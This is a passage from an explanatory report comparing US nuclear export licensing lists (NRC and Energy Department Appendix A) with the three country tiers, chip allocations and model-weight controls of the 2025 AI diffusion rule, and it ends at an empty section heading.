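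A company can send a reactor part to New Zealand under a general license, but New Zealand has no reactors. In practice, the company would use the permission for unfinished parts, perhaps by sending one to a machine shop there and bringing it back for an American power plant. The company needs an individual license to send a part to India, which has many reactors but is not on the component list.

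The design falls under the Energy Department's rules instead. Neither country is on Appendix A, so the company needs specific authorization for both, despite New Zealand's good standing with the NRC.

| Export | New Zealand | India |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 kg of natural uranium | General license | General license |
| 5 kg of natural uranium | General license | Individual NRC license |
| Minor reactor part | General license | Individual NRC license |
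| Unpublished reactor design | Specific authorization from the Energy Department | Specific authorization from the Energy Department |

To apply for an individual license, a company must pay a fee and submit a form that names everyone who will receive the goods, other than shipping firms. The company must also state the quantities, the shipping dates and what the goods are for. One application can cover several shipments and destinations.

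Applications to export to India also get extra review because it is on the restricted list. The NRC must send every application for an embargoed or restricted country to the Departments of State, Energy, Defense and Commerce, which advise on whether the export would be inimical to US defense and security. If the NRC has not finished its review within 60 days of receiving their advice, it must tell the applicant why. The commissioners who head the NRC review some applications themselves, including those for a first export of more than 250 kilograms of source material to a country on either list.

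### Why a place on the component list did not settle the matter for the Energy Department

New Zealand and the Philippines were already on the NRC's component list when the Department of Energy declined to add them to Appendix A in 2015. The department wanted its choice of destinations to be consistent with US security, diplomatic and trade policy, and permission to receive minor reactor parts is weak evidence that adding a country would be consistent with those policies.

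The two agencies also control different things, which is probably the better explanation. A reactor part does one job, and the NRC's license stops a buyer from collecting enough parts for a whole reactor, but a buyer can copy a design and reuse it. A government could reasonably trust a country with the part and still want to review transfers of knowledge.

The United Arab Emirates, Vietnam, Singapore and Thailand are on Appendix A but not on the component list, although this reasoning would suggest that any country trusted with reactor designs should also be trusted with parts. An American company can help a Thai utility design a reactor without applying to the Energy Department, but needs an individual license from the NRC to send it a minor component. A simple explanation is that the NRC last amended the component list in July 2014, before the Energy Department had added any of the four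 countries to Appendix A.

### Suspending a general license for one country

Creating a general license requires a formal rulemaking, but the NRC can remove a country from one at any time in response to "significant adverse developments" there. It treats the country's nonproliferation record as a key factor. The power to remove countries makes it less risky to leave so many eligible by default.

The NRC issued orders suspending general licenses for exports to China in 2021 and to Russia in 2022. Exporters must apply for an individual license for whatever a suspension order covers, but the order does not ban trade. An order can apply to fewer materials or recipients than the license it suspends. Neither country was on the component list, so the orders affected only exports of nuclear materials.

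The country lists do not reflect these orders. In July 2026, the eCFR still listed China and Russia as members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a status that makes a country eligible for gram shipments of plutonium-238, and it listed neither as embargoed or restricted. A company that read only the lists would conclude that it could send 10 kilograms of natural uranium to Russia without applying for a license. This gap can last for years, unlike the short delays in updating Appendix A.

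### The 2025 and 2026 revisions

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations within 18 months (Executive Order 14300). NRC's *The Sunset Rule* (2025) was the first resulting rule to change Part 110. Under this rule, the provision that makes only written interpretations by the NRC's general counsel binding expires on January 8, 2027, unless the NRC extends it. The rule did not change the general licenses or the country lists.

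A second rule, "Revisions to Export Requirement", is likely to matter more. The NRC's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* describes it as an effort to streamline Part 110 that should save the agency and industry money. The NRC planned to issue a final rule without first publishing a proposal for comment.

The new rule incorporates two earlier projects, according to NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026). One concerned exports of advanced reactors, many of which use gas, molten salt or liquid metal instead of water. NRC staff had explained that Part 110 was written for light- and heavy-water reactors, and the component license still covers only parts for those reactors. The other project would align the heavy-water rules with the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines. Neither project was mainly about which countries are eligible, though a broader streamlining could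 also change eligibility.

In March 2026, NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* gave June 18 as the rule's publication date, but the lists and limits were unchanged in mid-July. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), a tracker updated on September 1, gave the date as August 27. Anyone relying on the July text should check the Federal Register for this rule and for any orders suspending a license.

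## The three country tiers of the AI diffusion rule

The NRC lets most countries receive a few kilograms of natural uranium without an individual license, because such small amounts can do little harm. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security applied similar reasoning to computing power in the AI diffusion rule. Most countries could buy a limited number of advanced chips, and a company or government could get a higher limit by accepting US security conditions.

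The Bureau of Industry and Security released the rule on January 13, 2025, and published it in the Federal Register two days later (90 FR 4544). The Commerce Department dropped the rule before exporters had to comply with most of it, so officials never had to settle how its less clear provisions would work.

### What needed a license

The worldwide license requirement applied to chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, to very dense chips with a TPP of at least 1,600, and to servers containing either. It also covered chips made abroad with certain US technology, which the bureau had previously controlled mainly when they were going to countries of concern. Otherwise, a seller might have been able to ship Nvidia chips straight from Taiwan to Brazil without a license.

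Some exceptions protected ordinary trade. Outside the bottom tier, sellers did not need a license for chips that were not designed or marketed for data centers, such as powerful gaming cards. Private companies could also receive data-center chips to develop, manufacture or store them. A factory in Malaysia could therefore assemble servers without using up Malaysia's share of chips, but it could not train an AI model on those servers. Two days after releasing the diffusion rule, the bureau issued a second rule that amended two of the new exceptions, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025).

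The diffusion rule also covered model weights, the numbers that an AI model learns in training and that determine its output. This was the first US export control on weights, according to *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank. Developers needed a license to export the unpublished weights of a model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The bureau exempted models less capable than the best model with published weights, since a thief would have no reason to steal them.

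For weights, officials would presume approval if the recipient was from the top tier and denial otherwise. The bureau limited the quantity of chips but not of weights, because one stolen copy is enough to run the model and make more copies. Companies from the top tier could keep controlled weights in a middle-tier data center without a license if the building met certain security standards.

### The top, middle and bottom tiers

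The top tier consisted of 18 foreign destinations. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Ireland, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. The others were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. The bureau said it chose them because their governments had taken steps to prevent diversion of advanced technology and their companies were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served shared security and foreign policy interests.

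A company in one of these places could buy any number of chips without a license if its ultimate parent was also from the United States or the top tier. The buyer had to agree not to pass the chips on to companies from elsewhere and certify that, without the bureau's permission, it would not rent them to such companies to train models above the 10²⁶ threshold. The seller had to send the certificate to the bureau only if the buyer's total reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s. *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a White House fact sheet on the rule, therefore exaggerated slightly when it used the phrase "no restrictions".

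For the bottom tier, Country Group D:5 plus Macau, the bureau left its strict rules unchanged.

The middle tier was every country outside the other two tiers, and the bureau did not list them. *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025), from the think tank Brookings, put the number at about 150. The tier included Poland, India, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates. Tarvania, the invented country that US officials have never considered, would have been in it too. Its university could have bought a thousand H100s without a license, even though an American firm would have needed the Energy Department's approval to advise on the university's reactor.

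Buyers who did not qualify for an exception could apply for a license. Under a presumption of approval, officials grant the license unless they find a reason to refuse, and a presumption of denial works the other way around.

| Tier | Data-center chips available without a license | How officials would review license applications |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Any number, if the buyer's parent is also from the United States or the top tier | Presumption of approval |
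| Middle | Up to 26.9 million TPP a year per buyer, and more for approved operators | Presumption of approval until the country reaches its allocation, then a policy of denial |
| Bottom | None | Presumption of denial |

### Small orders and country allocations

The small-order exception let a middle-tier buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) per calendar year without a license. The limit applied to the ultimate parent company, so a corporate group could not multiply it by ordering through several subsidiaries. The seller had to ship directly to the buyer rather than through a distributor, and the buyer had to certify that it was still under its limit. The seller also had to notify the bureau before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP (about 200 H100s).

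The White House expected the overwhelming majority of chip orders to fall under this exception, especially those from universities, medical institutions and research organizations. It called the exception an improvement on the existing system. That was true for the United Arab Emirates, where advanced chips had needed a license since 2023, but the exception added paperwork for Poland, where universities had not needed a license before.

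Larger orders needed a license and counted against the country's allocation of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s. The allocation covered 2025 through 2027 and was the same for India as for Malta. Because the bureau set the limit in TPP rather than in chips, newer chips would have used it up faster. Nvidia's GB300 has a TPP of 60,000 by the Institute for Progress's figures, so the allocation would have covered only about 13,000 of them.

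The rule required applicants to attach a purchase order and generally gave them one year to ship. These conditions probably would have discouraged companies from reserving more of an allocation than they needed. The bureau planned to publish a running total for each country. Chips shipped before 2025 would not have counted toward the total, and a chip would have stopped counting if it broke, went missing or left the country.

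Small orders did not count against the allocation either. If 30 unrelated organizations in one country had each bought the maximum in a single year, they would together have bought about 807 million TPP, more than the country's allocation for all three years. The bureau probably accepted this because no single owner would have had enough chips to train a leading model.

### Approved data-center operators

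A company that wanted more chips could apply to become a "validated end user". After vetting the company, the bureau would let it receive chips without a license for each order. Companies from the United States and the top tier could apply for universal status, and companies from anywhere outside the bottom tier could apply for national status.

Universal status allowed a company to build data centers anywhere outside the bottom tier with a single approval. The bureau limited how the company could distribute its AI computing power:

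- **Outside the United States and the top tier:** at most 25 percent of the company's total.
- **In any one middle-tier country:** at most 7 percent.
- **Outside the United States, for US companies only:** at most 50 percent.

For example, a US company that owned the equivalent of a million H100s had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could put up to 250,000 in the middle tier, but no more than 70,000 in any one country, so it would have needed at least four countries to use the full 250,000. The total included chips owned by the company's parents and subsidiaries. Because the limits were percentages, a company that built more in the United States could also build more abroad.

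National status covered one company in one country, and the company needed a separate approval for each additional country. There was a fixed limit on the total each company was allowed to have installed in a country, and it rose over time. The table gives this limit.

| Period | Ceiling in TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| April–June 2025 | 949.5 million | 60,000 |
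| July–September 2025 | 1.27 billion | 80,000 |
| October–December 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| January–March 2026 | 1.90 billion | 120,000 |
| April–June 2026 | 2.69 billion | 170,000 |
| July–September 2026 | 3.48 billion | 220,000 |
| October–December 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 |
| 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

Several approved companies could operate in the same country, each with its own ceiling. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explained that their chips did not count against the country's allocation. A middle-tier country could therefore host far more than 50,000 H100s if the bureau approved the companies that owned them.

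In return, operators had to meet the detailed security conditions in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an unofficial copy of the regulation. A data center had to meet the standards of FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the US government's security program for cloud services. Its main server areas could not have windows, and it needed either patrolling guards or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. An independent assessor had to certify its security every year.

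Operators also had to report their chips to the bureau twice a year and end their dependence on advanced chips and networking equipment from bottom-tier companies. National operators had to provide customer lists and show how they would verify that the chips had not left the country, for example by timing signals to nearby secure servers. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* described the result as computing power "tethered to U.S. regulatory oversight" wherever companies installed it.

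An approved operator still needed the bureau's permission to train a model above the 10²⁶ threshold outside the United States and the top-tier countries. The operator could run finished models there and make limited changes to them.

### Why the parent company's headquarters mattered

A company can get around a rule based only on location by buying through a foreign subsidiary, and the bureau cited press reports that Chinese companies had already done so. The bureau therefore also considered where a buyer's ultimate parent had its headquarters.

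The bureau had applied this test to companies from arms-embargoed countries and Macau since 2023. The diffusion rule also used it to decide who could benefit from the top tier. A French company could buy chips for a data center in Paris without a license, but an Indian company in the same city needed a license unless its order was small or it was an approved operator.

For a larger order, the Indian company would have needed a license, and the rule was unclear about how officials would review its application because two provisions covered the company. One presumed approval for any shipment to France. The other applied a country allocation to any buyer headquartered in the middle tier, even if the chips were going elsewhere.

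The location of chips mattered even when their owner was American. A reliable owner cannot fully protect its chips from thieves or a local government that wants to seize them, and the bureau saw some risk of theft or diversion even in allied countries. This helps explain why the rule limited what US companies could build in the middle tier.

The headquarters test applied mainly to the company that owned the chips. If a different company operated them, both needed approved status. The rule treated renting separately and did not bar Chinese companies from all use of chips abroad. According to the White House, customers from countries of concern could use the chips for general purposes such as telecommunications and banking, but not to train advanced AI systems.

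### An example: 20,000 chips in Poland

Suppose a company wants to build a data center near Warsaw with 20,000 H100s, which have a combined TPP of about 317 million. Only the owner changes in the cases below.

A US cloud company with universal status could build the data center without a license, but it would have to notify the bureau 180 days before chips went to the new site. The 20,000 chips could make up no more than 7 percent of the company's computing power, so it would need the equivalent of about 286,000 H100s in total.

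The US company would also have needed permission to train the largest models in Poland. This restriction would have mattered in practice, because 20,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed on 16-bit numbers could perform 10²⁶ operations in about five months.

If the US company did not have universal status, it could apply for a license. Officials would presume approval because the company was American, but the chips would count against Poland's allocation. The rule did not make clear what would happen to such an application once Poland had used up its allocation.

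**A Polish company** without approved status would also need a license, because its order is almost 12 times the annual limit for small orders. Officials would presume approval as long as Poland had enough of its allocation left. The data center would use about 40 percent of the allocation, so Poland would have room for only two such projects.

The Polish company could instead apply for national status. Its 20,000 chips would fit under even the first ceiling of 40,000 and would not count against Poland's allocation. But the company would have to meet the security conditions, and the Polish government might have to reach an arrangement with the United States first.

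A company headquartered in China would face a presumption of denial even if it bought the chips through a Polish subsidiary. It could not use the small-order exception, apply for approved status, or draw on the unused part of Poland's allocation.

| Owner of the chips | Best available route | Would the chips count against Poland's allocation? |
|---|---|---|
| US cloud company | Universal status | No, unless it relied on a license |
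| Polish company | National status or a license | Only if it relied on a license |
| Company headquartered in China | A license application, which officials would probably refuse | Only if officials granted the license |

### Larger allocations for governments that signed security arrangements

A middle-tier government could have its country's allocation raised to as much as 1.58 billion TPP, or about 100,000 H100s, by giving the United States assurances that it would protect the chips. The White House said these arrangements would align the country's policies on export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States. The State and Commerce Departments would lead the negotiations. A company that wanted more chips than the allocation allowed could prompt talks by naming foreign officials for the US government to contact.

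The rule included a list for countries that had given these assurances, but the list was empty when the bureau published the rule, so no country had a larger allocation on the first day.

National status may have been a bigger reward for signing than the doubled country allocation, since a single national operator could have had 320,000 H100s by 2027, more than three times that allocation. The rule was inconsistent about whether a company's government had to sign first. One provision in AGORA's copy made an arrangement between the two governments a condition of national status for middle-tier companies, while another provided only that the United States might seek assurances before approving an operator.

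An arrangement would also have given the United States continuing influence. If either government ended it, the bureau could revoke the status of national operators in that country, and US cloud companies might lose permission to operate there under universal status. *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), from the Carnegie Endowment, an international affairs think tank, identified leverage for deals between countries as one of three priorities behind the rule, along with control over advanced technology and the promotion of US products.

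### The case for limiting quantities

The Biden administration wanted other countries to build their AI systems on American technology, but without helping US adversaries. The White House described the first aim as ensuring that "the world's AI runs on American rails." The administration also wanted the most advanced training to stay in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that US developers might need large data centers abroad to remain in the lead, so it could not keep all the chips in the United States.

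Earlier chip controls restricted every sale to countries of concern because the bureau believed that even a small number of advanced chips could benefit those countries' military and intelligence services. In most other countries, the bureau was concerned about large clusters, since training the most capable models required thousands of chips running for months.

Under a yes-or-no list, approving Brazil would let a company there build a cluster of any size, while restricting it would make a hospital apply for a license to buy one server. A quantity limit lets the hospital buy its server without a license but still requires a review of the large cluster.

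The bureau set the ceilings for national operators about 12 months behind the cluster size that it expected leading developers to need. The delay was also meant to give governments and companies time to study the risks of each generation of models and develop safeguards before the largest clusters spread. Meanwhile, people in middle-tier countries could still use leading models over the internet, because the rule added no new restrictions on that use.

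Quantity limits also gave companies a reason to improve their security. Hiring guards or paying for audits could help a middle-tier company qualify for a much higher chip limit under the diffusion rule, whereas under a simple approved-country list, these measures gain a data center in an approved country no extra chips. The bureau said it intended the country allocations to encourage companies to seek approved status.

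This reasoning required the bureau to predict the size of leading clusters up to three years ahead, and a mistake would have made its ceilings either too strict or useless. It published the figures through 2027 so that companies could plan, but set none for later years because the AI industry and security needs were changing. It planned to review later allocations annually.

The country allocation fits the argument less well than the operator ceilings. At about 50,000 H100s, it was higher than the first operator ceiling of 40,000, which the bureau considered a year behind the frontier. At 40 percent of their top speed, 50,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations, the rule's threshold for models, in about two months. A company that obtained a whole country's allocation in early 2025 could therefore have had enough computing power to train a model above that threshold.

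By 2027, the same allocation would have been less than a sixth of the operator ceiling. The allocation would have become a serious obstacle to training leading models only as the leading clusters grew. Giving India and Malta the same allocation makes some sense if the purpose is to limit the largest possible cluster, because a cluster is no less powerful in a small country. It makes much less sense for meeting ordinary demand, since India has far more companies and public services that might want chips.

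## Which allies each list trusts, and why

All 18 destinations in the diffusion rule's top tier except New Zealand are also on Appendix A, the Energy Department's list for nuclear technology. But Appendix A also includes 33 countries that the diffusion rule put in its middle tier. For example, an American company can design a reactor for a Polish utility without asking the government first. Under the diffusion rule, the company would have needed a license to sell that utility 20,000 AI chips, unless the utility was an approved data-center operator.

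### Fourteen destinations compared

The table uses Appendix A as it stood after Thailand was added in 2026, when the Department of Energy counted 51 entries. The NRC columns show the agency's lists in July 2026, and the reactor-component list comes from the eCFR. The last column gives each destination's tier in January 2025.

| Destination | On Appendix A? | On the NRC's restricted list? | On the NRC's component list? | AI tier |
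|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | Yes | No | Yes | Middle |
| Switzerland | Yes | No | Yes | Middle |
| New Zealand | No | No | Yes | Top |
| Israel | No | Yes | No | Middle |
| India | No | Yes | No | Middle |
| Singapore | Yes, since 2025 | No | No | Middle |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes | No | No | Middle |
| Saudi Arabia | No | No | No | Middle |
| Taiwan | Yes | No | Yes | Top |
| Vietnam | Yes | No | No | Middle |
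| Kazakhstan | Yes | No | No | Middle |
| Brazil | Yes | No | No | Middle |
| Mexico | Yes | No | No | Middle |
| Ukraine | Yes, with advance notice | No | No | Middle |

Nine of the 14 are on Appendix A but were in the middle tier of the AI rule. Only Taiwan had the best available status in every column.

The agencies disagreed most about Kazakhstan, Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates. The Energy Department authorized exports of ordinary reactor technology to all three in 2015. In 2023, the Commerce Department began requiring licenses to export advanced chips to them. In August 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security still listed Kazakhstan and Vietnam in Country Group D, its list of countries of concern.

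### Agreements between governments and judgments in Washington

A country usually negotiates a 123 agreement with the United States before it is placed on Appendix A. The Atomic Energy Act requires the partner to guarantee, among other things, that it will keep safeguards on what it receives, will not use it for weapons and will not pass it on without US consent. By the time the Secretary of Energy considers a country, officials usually have its signed guarantees and some inspection results to review.

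A 123 agreement mostly does not govern reactor designs. The Department of Energy described Euratom's agreement, for example, as applying to nuclear material and equipment, whereas Part 810 controls knowledge and assistance. Officials seem to treat an agreement, along with a government's record, as evidence of how that government will behave. Ukraine had no nuclear cooperation agreements of its own in 1986. By 2015 it had signed a 123 agreement, traded under it and built up what the department considered a responsible record on nonproliferation.

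The US chose the 18 members of the top AI tier on its own judgment, with no comparable negotiation. The White House said they had "robust technology protection regimes and technology ecosystems" aligned with US interests. Their governments did not have to sign anything or admit inspectors. AGORA's copy of the regulation lists the members by name and gives no criteria for joining.

Under the AI Diffusion Rule, only middle-tier governments could negotiate, and an agreement would have increased their chip allocation without moving them into the top tier. This is nearly the reverse of nuclear practice, where the United States normally signs an agreement with a country before giving it the most favorable treatment.

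The two systems also differ in how they treat people inside a listed country. The Energy Department considers an employee's nationality even when the employer is in a listed country. The diffusion rule was less strict about model weights, exempting permanent, regular employees of companies headquartered in the United States or the top tier. A French company's Indian employee could therefore have worked with a controlled model without a license. In effect, the bureau trusted the employer to supervise its staff.

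### Why the top tier was so short

A sound export-control system was not enough to put a country in the diffusion rule's top tier. The Commerce Department already had a way to identify countries with such systems: its Country Groups, which, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, reflect each country's export-control policy and practice and its membership in international control regimes. Group A has a column for each of four regimes, which cover conventional arms and related goods, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and nuclear exports. Poland, Switzerland, Austria, Greece and Portugal belong to all four, yet the rule put them in the middle tier. Taiwan, which belongs to none largely because of its diplomatic status, was in the top tier.

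The diffusion rule's choice of allies looks stranger when compared with another Commerce Department list. In December 2024, six weeks before the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* exempted 33 countries from certain license requirements for chipmaking equipment. The diffusion rule put 17 of them in the middle tier, including Poland and Switzerland. It put South Korea and Taiwan, which were not among the 33, in the top tier.

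| List | Countries | In the top AI tier | In the middle AI tier | EU members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appendix A, 2026 | 50 | 17 | 33 | 27 |
| NRC component list, July 2026 | 35 | 16 | 19 | 26 |
| Chipmaking-equipment exemption, December 2024 | 33 | 16 | 17 | 25 |
| Top AI tier, January 2025 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 10 |

The phrase "technology ecosystems" probably explains some of the choices. Taiwan and South Korea make advanced chips, and the Netherlands and Japan make the machines that chip factories depend on. Rationing Taiwan's access to chips made in its own factories would have been awkward. New Zealand has no such industry, but it shares intelligence with the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, all of which had unrestricted or top-tier status. I can find no equally good explanation for why Ireland and Norway ranked above Switzerland.

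Keeping the AI rule's top tier short may have mattered more than the merits of the countries just below the cutoff. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes US officials as wanting the United States and its closest allies to keep physical control of the ability to develop and run the most capable AI systems. On that view, each country added to the top tier spreads computing power more thinly, even if its government is reliable. Appendix A is meant to avoid unnecessary reviews of safe nuclear trade, so a longer list is better as long as every country on it is a safe destination. Placement in the middle AI tier was therefore weaker evidence of distrust than absence from Appendix A, although New Zealand shows that a country can be missing from Appendix A for reasons other than distrust.

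### One European market in two tiers

All 27 members of the European Union are on Appendix A. They belong to Euratom, which has its own inspectors and a single 123 agreement with the United States. Croatia did not need its own agreement when it joined in July 2013, but officials still had to decide to add it to Appendix A. The NRC has never added Croatia to its component list, although it last amended the list a year after Croatia joined.

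The diffusion rule had no equivalent category for the EU. It put ten members in the top tier: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The other 17 were in the middle tier, although goods move among all 27 without customs checks.

Suppose a German cloud company has data centers in Frankfurt and in Wrocław, Poland. It could have bought any number of chips for Frankfurt without a license. The top-tier exception did not cover Wrocław, because the recipient had to be both located and headquartered in top-tier countries. If the company later moved some of the servers from Frankfurt to Wrocław, the move would have been a reexport that needed US permission, even though there are no routine customs checks between Germany and Poland.

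A Polish company could have rented chips in Frankfurt for most purposes, though not to train the largest models without the bureau's permission.

There is a reasonable case for treating EU members separately. They share a regulation on exporting sensitive goods, but national authorities issue the licenses and enforce the rules, and some do it better than others. But a smuggler can buy chips in a well-policed member state and drive them to a poorly policed one. Separate treatment would have been better at limiting where companies built large data centers, which need a lot of electricity and are hard to hide, than at preventing smuggling.

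Until 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security listed Cyprus in Country Group D:5, alongside China and Russia, because of a US arms embargo. The State Department had been suspending Cyprus's embargoed status a year at a time, and the bureau's *Conforming and Clarifying Changes to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2024) removed Cyprus from the group to match. The State Department's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* then extended the suspension through September 2025, so Cyprus was in the middle tier when the diffusion rule came out.

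If the State Department had let its suspension of the arms embargo lapse, Cyprus would have fallen into the bottom tier even without the bureau amending its table, because the State Department's list prevails. The department renewed the suspension through September 2026, according to the Cyprus News Agency's *US extends suspension of arms embargo on the Republic of Cyprus*. Cyprus was on Appendix A the whole time, including while it was in D:5, so American companies could share ordinary reactor technology with a country that the Commerce Department classed as arms-embargoed.

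### Appendix A as the top AI tier

Replacing the bureau's chosen top tier with Appendix A is one way to test how well nuclear trust carries over to chips. With the 2026 list, the countries would move as follows.

| Result | Countries |
|---|---|
| Stay in the top tier (17) | Every top-tier destination except New Zealand |
| Move up, EU members (17) | Austria, Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Estonia, Greece, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia |
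| Move up, others (16) | Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Mexico, Morocco, Philippines, Singapore, South Africa, Switzerland, Thailand, Turkey, Ukraine, United Arab Emirates, Vietnam |
| Move down (1) | New Zealand |

Chile's entry is awkward because it covers only certain nuclear projects, which have no counterpart in chip sales. No country would move up from the bottom tier, because Appendix A includes neither Macau nor any country in Country Group D:5.

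On the day the bureau published the diffusion rule, 30 countries would have moved up instead of 33, because the Energy Department had not yet added the Philippines, Singapore or Thailand. FindLaw's *10 CFR Pt. 810, App. A*, an unofficial copy marked current as of January 2, 2025, still listed Colombia and Egypt, which the Energy Secretary had removed two years earlier. Anyone who used that copy would have moved those two countries up as well.

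Some of these changes look sensible. The EU would be in one tier, and Switzerland would get the status its export controls seem to merit. Other changes are hard to defend. New Zealand would lose its unlimited access to chips because it has no 123 agreement, which it hardly needs without any reactors. India and Israel would stay in the middle tier. Their absence from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty matters a great deal for reactor technology but is weak evidence of whether an Indian company would resell its chips.

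Under the actual rule, a US cloud company with universal status could put at most 7 percent of its AI computing power in the UAE. If the UAE were in the top tier, the only remaining limit would be that the company must keep half in the United States, so it could put the other half in the UAE. This would defeat the aim of keeping the most powerful systems with the closest allies.

The change would also help some countries with large data-center plans but not others, for reasons unrelated to computing. CSIS said Malaysia, India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the UAE had much to lose from the diffusion rule. Indonesia, Singapore and the UAE would move up, but not Malaysia, which CSIS said was on track to become the world's third-largest data-center country by 2026.

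A narrower version works better, in which the bureau would have promoted only the middle-tier countries that were on both Appendix A and its own list for chipmaking equipment. Switzerland and every middle-tier EU member except Cyprus and Malta meet that test, sixteen countries in all. Kazakhstan, Vietnam and the UAE do not. But the equipment list alone would give almost the same result, adding only Iceland.

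### Whether trust with reactors implies trust with chips

The thought experiment has some appeal because nuclear technology sounds more dangerous than computer chips. If the United States trusts Poland with reactors, it seems odd not to trust it with servers. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. A place on Appendix A shows that the United States trusts a country with reactor technology.
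2. Reactor technology is at least as dangerous as AI chips.
3. A country that can be trusted with something dangerous can be trusted with anything less dangerous.

The United States trusts the countries listed in Appendix A with ordinary reactor technology, but even Britain and Japan need specific authorization for enrichment and reprocessing. The top AI tier had no such exclusion for chips, and a British company could have bought enough of the best ones to train a leading model. If a cluster of that size is the AI counterpart of an enrichment plant, then nuclear practice supports reviewing it in Britain as well as in Poland.

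A nuclear weapon is more dangerous than almost anything done with a chip so far, but an ordinary power reactor is a long way from a weapon. The Nuclear Energy Institute argued in the 2015 rulemaking that light-water reactor technology was ubiquitous and that foreign vendors sold it more freely than American ones did. The Energy Department kept its controls because these reactors produce plutonium. Still, an American refusal prevents less harm if the buyer can get a similar design from France or South Korea. In early 2025, buyers had fewer good alternatives to American-designed AI chips, so refusing to sell them could accomplish more.

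The harms from chips are also broader and less certain. The White House worried about offensive cyber operations and mass surveillance, among other things. A government could use chips for surveillance soon after they arrived. Nuclear weapons would be a worse outcome, but a country that wanted them from a new reactor would have to build it, run it and then separate the plutonium from the used fuel, which is a long and visible process.

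The weakest premise is that trust carries over from reactors to chips, because the reasons for trusting a country with one may not apply to the other. Kazakhstan could account for every kilogram of its uranium while its customs officers ignored shipments of servers. Conversely, the Bureau of Industry and Security trusted New Zealand with chips, although the country had none of the agreements that support nuclear trade.

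A country's place on Appendix A is still some evidence that it would keep a promise about chips, because countries on that list have usually negotiated with the United States on a sensitive subject and kept their word. This supports offering them a path to better treatment, but not giving them the best treatment automatically.

### What inspectors can check

Nuclear inspectors have an advantage because they look for a physical material. They can weigh uranium, measure its enrichment, seal containers and compare the results with the operator's records. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount a country would need for a first bomb, and it plans inspections to detect the loss of that much. It can also swab equipment for particles that reveal undeclared work.

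Inspectors cannot do the same for the knowledge that Part 810 controls, because an engineer who has learned to design a reactor can take that knowledge anywhere, and no inspection will show that it has spread. Safeguards still help indirectly. A government needs a reactor, fuel and a way to process the fuel to turn a stolen design into a weapon, and inspectors have a reasonable chance of noticing those.

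Chips are easy to count, and an auditor can compare their serial numbers with sales records, but checking what the chips are doing is much harder. A server training a weather model looks the same from the outside as one training a model for a foreign army, so the auditor would have to rely on the operator's records or on monitoring software. A smuggled chip also works as soon as someone plugs it in, so there is no further process for inspectors to discover.

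In January 2025 no international agency inspected data centers for these purposes. The diffusion rule's audits applied to approved operators, mostly for middle-tier projects, while an ordinary top-tier buyer only had to sign a certificate. The United States therefore relied on top-tier governments to catch violations.

### Allies and gatekeepers

An ally shares important interests with the United States and may have promised to defend it. A gatekeeper keeps controlled goods from leaving its territory for the wrong destination. Many countries are both, but the AI rule's tiers did not match alliance membership. Of the 31 NATO members other than the United States, 19 were in the middle tier, including Poland and the Baltic states. Ireland, which is not in NATO, and Taiwan, which has no defense treaty with the United States, were in the top tier.

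To enforce export controls well, a country needs laws that cover the item, customs officers who can recognize it, prosecutors willing to charge local companies, and enough staff for the volume of trade through its ports. Even a loyal ally can fall short on any of these. Wanting to keep buying American technology may lead a country that is not an ally to enforce the rules well.

Kazakhstan has been a cooperative nuclear partner, but it belongs to a customs union with Russia, so goods can cross their long border without the usual customs checks. This matters much more for a box of chips than for a reactor vessel, which is enormous and has few possible uses.

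The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring licenses for advanced chip exports to the UAE in 2023, but by August 2026 it had moved the country from Group D to Group A. In the UAE, however, one license exception for trusted destinations is open only to companies the bureau has approved by name. This lets the bureau rely less on Emirati officials to identify reliable buyers.

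## Objections from countries ranked low

Krzysztof Gawkowski, Poland's deputy prime minister and digital affairs minister, said the US government did not tell Poland in advance that it would be in the middle tier of the AI rule. He called the decision "incomprehensible" and said Washington did not understand that it had "a loyal ally" in Poland, according to the Polish state news agency PAP's *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions* (2025). No US official had called Poland a threat, but its ranking below Germany, France and Ireland was public.

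Opponents of the AI Diffusion Rule argued that publicly ranking countries offends US partners, who will buy from China as a result. Companies and governments had made similar complaints about US nuclear controls since the 1970s, so there is some history to test the argument against.

### European governments

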